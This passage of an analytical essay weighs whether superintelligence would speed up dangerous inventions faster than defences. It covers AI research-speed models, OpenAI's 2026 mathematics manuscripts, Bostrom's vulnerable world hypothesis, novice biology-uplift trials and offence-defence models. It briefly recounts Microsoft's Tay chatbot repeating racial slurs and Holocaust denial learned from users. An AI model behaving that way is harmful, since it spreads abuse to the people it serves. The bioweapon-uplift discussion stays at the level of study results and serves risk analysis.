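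A safe superintelligence may face more delay of this kind than an unsafe one. Davidson notes that people may want to approve decisions about ethics, safety or law, and AI systems that think a hundred times as fast as humans would then have to wait for that approval. In the extreme version of this view, no amount of thinking could more than double or triple the pace of AI progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add physical limits to their equation by splitting research effort, *S*, into thinking, *C*, and physical work and equipment, *P*, with *S* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3. The exponent 0.7 comes from labour's share of American research spending. If *P* doesn't grow, a 620-fold rise in *S* requires roughly a 10,000-fold rise in *C*. Their conservative projection for the rise in *C* is still a thousand times larger than that. The slow factories described above would help only slightly, since 16 times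 as much equipment multiplies *S* by 2.3.

This version assumes, however, that enough thinking can make up for a lack of equipment. In a footnote, they try a more pessimistic equation, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which AI researchers take on the easily divided tasks first and are soon left with experiments that have to run one after another. Ten million times the research effort then raises the growth rate of technology only about 13-fold, even without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. They admit that the case for a tenfold speed-up is then no longer clear.

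MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons for thinking that AI research can replace many physical experiments. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing one experiment and analysing its results. They could also search old data again and, in some fields, use simulations instead of experiments. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced in one year what would have taken laboratory methods 80 years. But they also note that a predicted shape doesn't explain how a protein works, and that AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements, which not every field has.

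MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still. Productivity figures may not reflect this progress because, as they acknowledge, a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when its products become cheap. The average is the wrong measure for dangerous capabilities, because knowing that computer science had advanced by a century would not help much in predicting when someone could build a new pathogen.

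### Which delays also slow dangerous work

Some of these delays apply to a weapon as much as to a medicine, but others exist mainly to protect patients and the public, and someone willing to harm people can ignore many of those.

| Delay | Effect on useful research | Effect on dangerous research |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that take calendar time | Slows most physical and biological work | Similar, unless the maker accepts an untested result |
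| Clinical trials | Add years to new treatments | Almost none for a weapon |
| Scarce materials | Slow hardware and some chemistry | Strong for nuclear weapons, slight for software |
| Capital | Slows anything that needs new plants | Strong for small groups, weaker for states |
| Regulation | Slows those who obey it | Weak for secret or state programmes, though controls on supplies may still work |

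A weapon-maker can thus skip clinical trials, the biggest source of delay in medicine. A drug company has to show that its product works and is safe enough to sell, while an attacker only needs something harmful enough and may not care about side effects.

Skipping tests is risky for an attacker, though, because an untested weapon may fail, and biological systems often behave differently from what their designers expect. How much protection this gives depends on how well a superintelligence could predict the result without an experiment. That ability would also make useful biology much faster, so one can't consistently assume that simulations will transform medicine while attackers still need trial and error.

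The need for materials and capital probably gives more dependable protection, because a better idea doesn't by itself produce enriched uranium or a large factory. It protects less against states, which can afford both, and will protect less once robots make factories cheap. The cost of computing power is almost the only protection it offers against software attacks.

### Feedback loops in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, researchers could test parts of this account against working systems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI is already speeding up AI research enough that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed.

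Their condition for progress to accelerate by itself is that the product of three responses is greater than one. These are how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. For the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise the productivity of that research by at least 15 percent. A rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers gives about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. The loop therefore seems too weak to sustain itself, although they find that it has been getting stronger and don't rule out that it could soon cross the threshold.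 Both the data and the model are very uncertain.

This counts mainly against the aggressive version of the century-in-a-decade estimate, because the conservative version already assumes that AI does not accelerate its own improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same kind of loop, likewise finds that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. It also finds that a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, so a steady pace in 2026 is only limited reassurance.

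Cunningham and colleagues also describe two ways a real acceleration could be limited. AI might get better at only one part of AI research. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, efficiency only doubles, and then the acceleration ends. Or AI might become excellent at improving algorithms without improving as much at other useful work. They suggest that this "narrow" acceleration would be strongest where answers are easy to check, as in much of mathematics and coding.

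### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians normally spend months or years checking a single major result.

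The verification is far from complete. An OpenAI representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). Three is a small share of 722, but those withdrawals came after only one day of checking.

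Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. One of these is a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, is fairly confident in the proof because of its Lean certificate. He adds that people appear to have understood almost none of the 372 results so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for many years, found the text unclear and full of references to earlier work, with no explanation of why they apply.

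Even a correct Lean proof may not match the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published its model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The model had developed the solution in about 88 hours. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different ones. The same article reports three further claims from October 26, including a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, which OpenAI has not released while a committee of five physicists examines it.

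Some results may also be less new than they looked. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented an earlier batch in August. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. If people had already found the central ideas, the model saved less time than the age of the problems suggests.

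The release is still strong evidence that AI can now produce candidate proofs far faster than people can check them. Whether checking becomes the bottleneck depends on who uses the results. Human mathematicians have to understand a proof before they can build on it, but an AI system might continue from a Lean certificate without waiting for them. Results without a certificate are riskier, because a mistake in one can spread to every result that relies on it, as the sign error did.

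Most of these theorems are also some way from becoming technology. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists claims of faster methods for multiplying integers and matrices, operations that computers perform constantly. Such theoretical gains often appear only for numbers or matrices too large for anyone to use.

### How much faster, field by field

The second premise is strongest for software. The system can write, run and correct a program within minutes, with hardly any physical work. Among recent achievements of AI systems, Genewein and colleagues list moving a codebase of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. They also list finding, confirming and drafting repairs for nearly a thousand weaknesses in Linux, a widely used operating system, that could let an ordinary user gain greater control of a computer. A list of successes can't establish an average speed-up,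 but the Linux case shows that useful and dangerous discoveries can accelerate together, since an attacker could use the same weaknesses. People still have to adopt new software, which slows its benefits more than it slows an attacker.

The premise that a superintelligence would speed up discovery is also strong for mathematics, if it means producing results. It is weaker for results that people can understand and trust, and weaker still for practical inventions. A superintelligence would probably write better explanations and check its work more carefully than the systems of 2026 do, so the large number of unreadable proofs now appearing may be temporary.

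A superintelligence would speed up biology less than software but more than heavy industry. It could quickly propose proteins, drugs and experiments, and make much better use of existing data. Cells would still take time to grow, and patients would still take time to recover or fall ill. A tenfold speedup is therefore plausible for design but much less plausible for approved treatments, at least in the first years. An attacker wouldn't need approval, so their speedup would be closer to tenfold, but they would still have to get a living thing to behave as designed.

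The premise that a safe superintelligence would speed up invention is weak for hardware at first but may become strong later. Better designs for chips, reactors or drones could come almost at once, but companies would still have to order machines and construct buildings. Even Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite as an extremely fast project, took ten months to build. If robots can eventually build more robots and factories without human labour, these delays will shrink each time the number of robots and factories doubles. A state or company that already owned large factories when the superintelligence arrived would still have a head start of several years.

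## Whether faster invention uncovers more dangerous capabilities

A faster search turns up more dangers only if there are more to find. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the best-known discussion of this question, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been some shade of grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, and nobody can put a drawn ball back.

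He finds no civilization that destroyed itself with its own invention, though he does find some that were destroyed by other people's inventions. For many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, European ships and weapons could count as a black ball.

### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. In his main thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

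Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread it. Even if he had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have guessed at the reason, some of them correctly, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery themselves. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, keep everyone under constant surveillance, and execute on the spot anyone who kept some of the materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken to build any more.

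Nuclear bombs are hard to make because of a fact about uranium and plutonium that nobody chose and nobody knew when the research began.

### The exact claim

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if people keep developing technology, they will at some point gain capabilities that would almost certainly devastate civilization, unless it has first moved far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

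- States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest. Bostrom's name for the few who are willing to destroy civilization is the "apocalyptic residual".

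Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far short of an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology could end humanity. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

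The hypothesis also doesn't specify when a civilization would reach the dangerous capabilities. It would reach them whether it invented slowly or quickly, as long as it kept inventing, so the hypothesis alone gives no reason to prefer slow invention.

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, which differ in who does the damage and why.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
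| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to use a devastating capability | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first with nuclear weapons survives |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | "Worse global warming": ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and its makers go ahead in good faith | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the planet into another form of matter |

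A more destructive technology can create a Type 1 vulnerability even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a biological weapon that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which today would mean over 8,000 people.

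The other types don't require such people. During the Cold War, each superpower could strike back after an attack, largely because its missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes them easy to track. Each side would then have reason to fire first, if only from fear that the other would. A navy could create this danger by asking an obedient superintelligence for better ocean sensors, even if no one wanted a war.

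### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen counts a cheap and easy technology as a recipe for ruin if it could end humanity or kill, say, more than 90 percent of people. The claim that one exists is much stronger than Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, so someone could be sure that there are no recipes for ruin and still accept the hypothesis. Easy nukes would not qualify as a recipe for ruin, because each bomb destroys only one city, and neither would a safe first strike, because only a great power could carry it out.

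In his 2023 notes, Nielsen imagines a planet where a dangerous recipe exists and nobody suspects it. The atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and the sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin, inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns so hot that it can break down carbon dioxide and use the oxygen. With a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, anyone could start a fire that spread from grain to grain across the planet. The inhabitants would find this idea absurd until they knew enough chemistry to explain it, and by then they would also know how to start the fire.

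The same chemistry wouldn't threaten the Earth, which has a different kind of sand. Nielsen once thought that physics and the level of technology determined whether recipes for ruin exist, but he changed his mind because of cases like this. Whether a disease can cause a pandemic, for instance, depends partly on what people's immune systems can already fight. So a recipe could appear or disappear as the world changes, without any new discovery about physics.

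The story of the planet shows that a recipe for ruin is possible under conditions Nielsen chose for that purpose, but it isn't evidence of how likely one is in our world.

### From "often" to "always"

Nielsen's more general reason to expect dangerous discoveries is that useful and harmful knowledge have the same source. Understanding gives people control, which they can usually use to help or to harm, as the gene therapists can. Nielsen concludes that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". He finds it hard to see, for example, how quantum mechanics could have given people computer chips without nuclear weapons.

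The argument moves quickly from "very often" to "intrinsically". Nielsen partly concedes this in a footnote. He writes that the picture of a dial that turns both ways is only a heuristic, and that it doesn't fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction that either takes off or doesn't. His more modest argument is that deep understanding comes before all its applications, good and bad, and that there is no reason to assume in advance that either kind will predominate. He considers it an empirical question which kind does in our universe.

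"Always linked" can mean that every broad theory has some harmful use, which is plausible, partly because people can hurt someone with almost any knowledge. It can also mean that nobody can have a particular benefit without the matching danger, but quantum mechanics doesn't show this. A chip factory can't produce a bomb, and building one took the Manhattan Project, which cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. People could have made chips without building the bomb, although they would still have known roughly how to build one. Chemists can likewise make individual mirror-image molecules without making mirror life.

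The link also does not show how large the harm is. A baker who knows how to make bread rise also knows how to keep it flat, which does little harm. Knowledge that lets someone kill on a very large scale may be rare, even though knowledge with some harmful use is common.

However, the premise about discovery doesn't need the word "always". A superintelligence would speed up many fields at once. If even a small and steady share of its findings were dangerous on a large scale, more findings per year would mean more dangerous ones. "Always" matters mainly to someone who hopes to keep the useful discoveries and avoid the harmful ones, which would be impossible if the two always came together.

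### Castle Bravo

In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated an early thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had calculated a yield of 6 megatons and expected between 4 and 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The designers had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion, but the other contributed more. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

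Physicists had also made a more important calculation, about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, realised in 1942 that it might be hot enough to do so. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues concluded that thermonuclear bombs would not ignite the atmosphere either. Bostrom and Nielsen both remark that it was fortunate the scientists were right about the atmosphere and wrong only about the lithium.

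Castle Bravo is good evidence that outstanding experts can miss a dangerous fact about nature and be overconfident, since the yield was nearly twice the top of their predicted range. It is weaker evidence that harmless research leads to weapons, because these experts were building a weapon and got a more powerful one of the same kind. Early nuclear physics is a better example of that. Ernest Rutherford was trying to understand the atom, and in 1933, twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima, he dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of it as "moonshine".

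A superintelligence would probably have got the lithium right, so Castle Bravo is also a small argument for having one.

### Sooner, otherwise never, or in more hands

The premise about discovery includes two claims, that some dangers would arrive sooner and that people alone would never have found others. In his 2025 essay, Nielsen also expects superintelligence to reduce the expertise and resources needed for dangerous work. Faster invention alone supports only the claim that dangers would arrive sooner.

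| Claim | Does speed alone support it? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The same dangers arrive sooner | Yes | The dangers exist, in fields that the system speeds up |
| Dangers arrive that people would never have found | Only if human invention would otherwise have stopped | The system searches where people would not have |
| Dangers come within reach of more people | No | The system reduces the skill, money or equipment required, and many people can use it |

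Faster invention would, almost by definition, bring the same dangers sooner, but it is less clear that this makes things worse. Bostrom points out that timing can matter even if people eventually develop every technology they can, because a weapon may do more damage in one political situation than in another. Delay helps if civilization is getting better at handling dangers over the decades. But he also describes vulnerabilities as ending once people can afford a protective technology. If a protection would normally come 50 years after the danger, and research on both runs ten times as fast, the world is exposed for only five years.

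Speed alone does not uncover dangers that people would never have found. If inventions came in a fixed order, a system working ten times as fast as people would reach the thousandth invention in a tenth of the time, but it would be the same invention. The system would have to search differently to find inventions outside that sequence.

Nielsen has a reason to think there is no such list. The number of possible designs grows exponentially as technology gets more complicated, so almost none of the possible technologies will ever exist, however long people search. What people find depends on where they look, and new weapons usually come from better understanding, which guides the search. Even over billions of years, chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the ways molecules can be arranged, so an easy catastrophe may be possible without having already happened by accident. A superintelligence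 with a better grasp of chemistry could go straight to arrangements that neither chance nor human chemists would have reached. It might also bypass dangers that human researchers would have stumbled on.

Dangerous capabilities become available to more people only when discoveries spread or become easier to use. A government could use a closely guarded superintelligence to design a hundred new weapons without bringing any amateur closer to having one. A much slower system could discover nothing and still make existing dangers more accessible by teaching people what is already known. Researchers have tested whether the AI models of 2025 can do this.

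### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with dual-use laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

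The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is not evidence that AI helped or hindered.

The other results slightly favor AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success rate.

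The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder. Even if AI had doubled participants' odds of success, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

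The results were very different for work done at a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than when a novice was using them.

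One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Consistent with this, participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models of 2025 also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. On one of the core tasks, the original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had made the right choices on paper before starting the practical work. The reanalysis reduced this to 29. Since 12 people completed the task, a lack of practical skill stopped fewer people than it had seemed. The paper also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

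The 2025 trial is decent evidence that AI models of that time didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is poor evidence about the models of 2026, and as of November 2026 nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. The 2025 trial is hardly relevant to a superintelligence, which could watch a beginner's hands through a camera and correct each mistake.

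In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) thinks such laboratories can also reduce the practical expertise their users need. He discusses one in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. People still built this laboratory, kept it supplied and helped when equipment failed, and he notes that the work doesn't show that a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

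### Reasons to doubt the premise

The simplest objection to the premise about discovery is that black balls may not exist. People have been inventing things for thousands of years without drawing one, and some of the dangers that physicists feared turned out not to be real. Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which proved impossible. In 1950 Szilard proposed a type of nuclear weapon and thought that a few of them could make the whole world uninhabitable, but even Nielsen doubts that it would be so destructive.

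Experts have also wrongly dismissed dangerous inventions as unworkable. Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief military adviser and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, told Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen compares the debate about superintelligence to early arguments about global warming, when leading scientists reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory climate models came only decades later, and he thinks the superintelligence debate is still at the stage of simple models.

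The absence of a black ball so far is only somewhat reassuring, because the search has been slow and has covered very little of what is possible, and because a civilization that had drawn one might have nobody left to record it. In any case, the premise requires only that some future inventions would let people do harm on a very large scale, even if none of them is a black ball. Nuclear weapons show that such inventions are possible.

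Another objection is that people partly choose what to invent. Bostrom accepts this and revises his urn metaphor. He ties some of the balls together with elastic, so that drawing one drags others along. He also suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, so that people can leave some alone. For example, he would discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build.

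This objection undermines the idea that dangerous inventions must increase in proportion to all inventions. It is less reassuring about the total number of dangerous ones, because Bostrom also replaces the single hand in the urn with a crowd of prospectors hoping for "gold and glory, and citations". Even if most of them leave a ball alone, someone else can still take it. A superintelligence that made research cheap would let more people join the crowd.

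A superintelligence might also foresee a technology's dangers without building it. Physicists did this when they checked whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and a superintelligence could do it faster and for many more technologies. How much this would help depends on the type of vulnerability.

A safe superintelligence would help most with hidden risks such as strangelets, where everyone involved wants to avoid the disaster and lacks only the knowledge to do so. It would help less where people have an incentive to go ahead anyway. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to determine whether it would happen. They might have tested the bomb regardless, for fear that Germany would get one first. A superintelligence that could answer the question in a week would have spared them that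 choice, but they would still have feared Germany.

Foresight could do harm in the case of easy nukes, because knowing exactly what the danger is means knowing how to make the bomb. Even a vague warning can be a clue. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. McPhee published the remark in 1974, and at least two people then worked out plausible designs for home-made bombs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because plutonium and enriched uranium are still hard to get.

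## Whether defences would speed up as much as threats

The argument's fourth premise is that defences and institutions would speed up less than threats. This doesn't follow from threats coming faster, because a superintelligence that discovers a new poison can start looking for an antidote the same day. Whether the premise is true depends on the kind of attack, who pays for protection, and how long a defence takes to put in place once someone has thought of it.

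### The balance of offence and defence

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending against attacks. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that there are many such balances, because each depends on who is fighting, by what means and for what purpose. A traditional measure is the ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. This measure assumes that $6 million would then be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that it often wouldn't be, because the balance can shift when both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same.

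If a country builds a wall along only half of its border, an attacker can go around it. Doubling the budget to finish the wall therefore much more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered, and Germany attacked through Belgium in 1940.

They find the same pattern in a simple model of software. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds *D*. The defender has missed a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all the flaws, so the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

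*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table shows this for a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. The last column instead shows the result if defenders fix only one in ten of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use, if defenders fix all they find | Flaws attackers can use, if defenders fix a tenth |
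|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |

In the middle column, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found most of the flaws. In the last column, extra effort helps the attacker at every level of effort, as it does whenever defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find.

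The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but almost every update does. On the other hand, if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defender.

### When defenders cannot cover everything

Growth helps the defender in the end only if the defender can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible for a warship defending itself against missiles, because a dense enough cloud of interceptors would get in its own way. They use a standard formula for the number of missiles that hit the ship:

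hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Here *A* is the number of missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and *Q* the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. If *P* is 0.9 and *Q* is 1, then with one interceptor per missile, ten missiles produce one hit and a thousand produce a hundred. A hundred hits sink the ship, even though the defence still stops 90 percent of the missiles. To keep the number of hits down to one, the ship would need 3,000 interceptors, three per missile. A hundredfold increase in missiles therefore requires a three-hundredfold increase in interceptors.

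Whether defences keep pace with threats matters for existential catastrophe because a single successful attack could be enough to cause one. If cheap research lets ten times as many people attempt an attack, defenders have to cut the share that succeeds to a tenth of its previous level to keep the danger the same.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later work. Covering every point of attack would mean protecting nearly everyone who could catch or spread the disease, but that may be affordable. Nielsen, crediting Carl Shulman, observes that laboratory space built to contain dangerous germs costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property, with both at very roughly $1,000 a square foot. He infers that if biological disasters became common or severe enough, society might have both the incentive and the capacity to secure all its buildings. Rebuilding or refitting them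 would still take much longer than designing a virus.

### Richer and more numerous defenders

Far more people want to prevent mass killing than want to commit it. Governments and large companies also have more money than any cult, and they would have the same AI or better. In the model of software flaws, a defender who puts in twice the attacker's effort and fixes every flaw it finds never leaves more than 12.5 usable flaws out of 100, compared with 25 when their efforts are equal. The defender finds all 100 flaws by the time the attacker has found 50.

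*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites evidence that societies invest more in safety and become less likely to go to war as they get richer. If AI makes people much richer before it makes catastrophic weapons easy to build, they may be more careful by the time such weapons arrive.

Some historical evidence suggests that defences can keep pace with threats. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises the view of the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who argues that attack and defence have both improved enormously in computing and biology over the last century without the balance shifting much. He expects that AI might follow the same pattern. Nielsen likewise notes that interpersonal violence has gradually fallen over the past four centuries, when science and technology most increased what one person could do.

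*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears that the balance between attack and defence will be badly upset to predictions that "peak oil" would bring down civilization. Oil did become expensive, but high prices also give people a reason to drill elsewhere and burn less. Attacks could have a similar effect, since every loss gives the victims a reason to spend more on defence.

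Critics doubt that the historical record is this reassuring. Part of Tabarrok's evidence is a graph of death rates in conflict, which shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far easier to destroy a city than to protect one, but fear of retaliation has since helped keep anyone from using them.

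The comparison with oil also holds only if there is a long series of losses that people survive and learn from. That is true of credit card fraud, but it would not be true of an engineered pandemic that killed most people the first time. A superintelligence could also shorten the series by making severe attacks possible before mild ones had prompted much spending on defence. The opposing case is therefore good for ordinary crime and most kinds of war, but weakest for the disasters that matter most here.

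### Who pays for safety

Greater wealth helps defenders only if they spend it on defence. Nielsen distinguishes safety that markets supply from safety that they undersupply. Markets supply it well when customers suffer the harm soon and can see what caused it. After several De Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, broke up in mid-air in the 1950s, the manufacturer strengthened the cabins, but sales never recovered, and rivals learned to build safer aircraft. The deputy head of safety at a major airline once told Nielsen that if he could change anything, he would make the seats face backwards. He said this would be very slightly safer, but that passengers hate it. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strong the demand for safety is in this industry. It also shows that even in aviation, customers get the amount of safety they want, which may be less than engineers could provide.

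Markets protect people less well when harm appears decades later, as with asbestos, or falls on people outside the transaction, as with pollution and fire. A householder who saves money on wiring also endangers the neighbours. According to Nielsen, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, or nearly 2 percent of its economic output. The money went into materials, detection and compliance with building codes, many of which people dislike. Nobody would have bought all this protection voluntarily, so fire safety is an encouraging example of what laws can achieve, though the expense is discouraging.

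The history of CFCs involves both safety for customers and safety for everyone else. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were safer for customers but slowly damaged the ozone layer. A treaty, the Montreal Protocol, eventually solved that problem. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen adds that DuPont, the largest producer, came to support the change after some hesitation. It had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from them. He wonders how the treaty would have fared if DuPont had fought it.

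AI companies already have commercial reasons to supply some safety, such as avoiding embarrassments like Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which in 2016 quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. But suppose a drug company's AI system advances the general understanding of viruses, and years later a stranger uses that understanding, with another company's system, to build a weapon. The victims wouldn't be customers of either company, and no court could easily assign the blame. Nielsen expects many of the dangers of superintelligence to be like this, so he expects the market to do little about them.

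That leaves laws, treaties and public programmes, which he says change only as fast as institutions do. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by imagining the last century's technological progress with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. When they compress that century into a decade, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a course chosen within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

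AI could speed up institutions as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators might find deals that human diplomats miss, because each side could show its secrets to a system that retains only the final agreement. Privacy-preserving monitoring could help countries check that others were keeping a treaty. These tools would shorten delays caused by missing information or mistrust. They would do less to shorten elections, public consultation or the time a minister needs to understand a proposal. Some of this delay is unavoidable if people are to decide for themselves, and an institution could remove it only by handing decisions to the AI.

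### Software security in 2026

Software is the one field where AI has already sped up the search for dangers enough for outsiders to see how defenders respond. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses a model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws so that developers can fix them. The work covered more than a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

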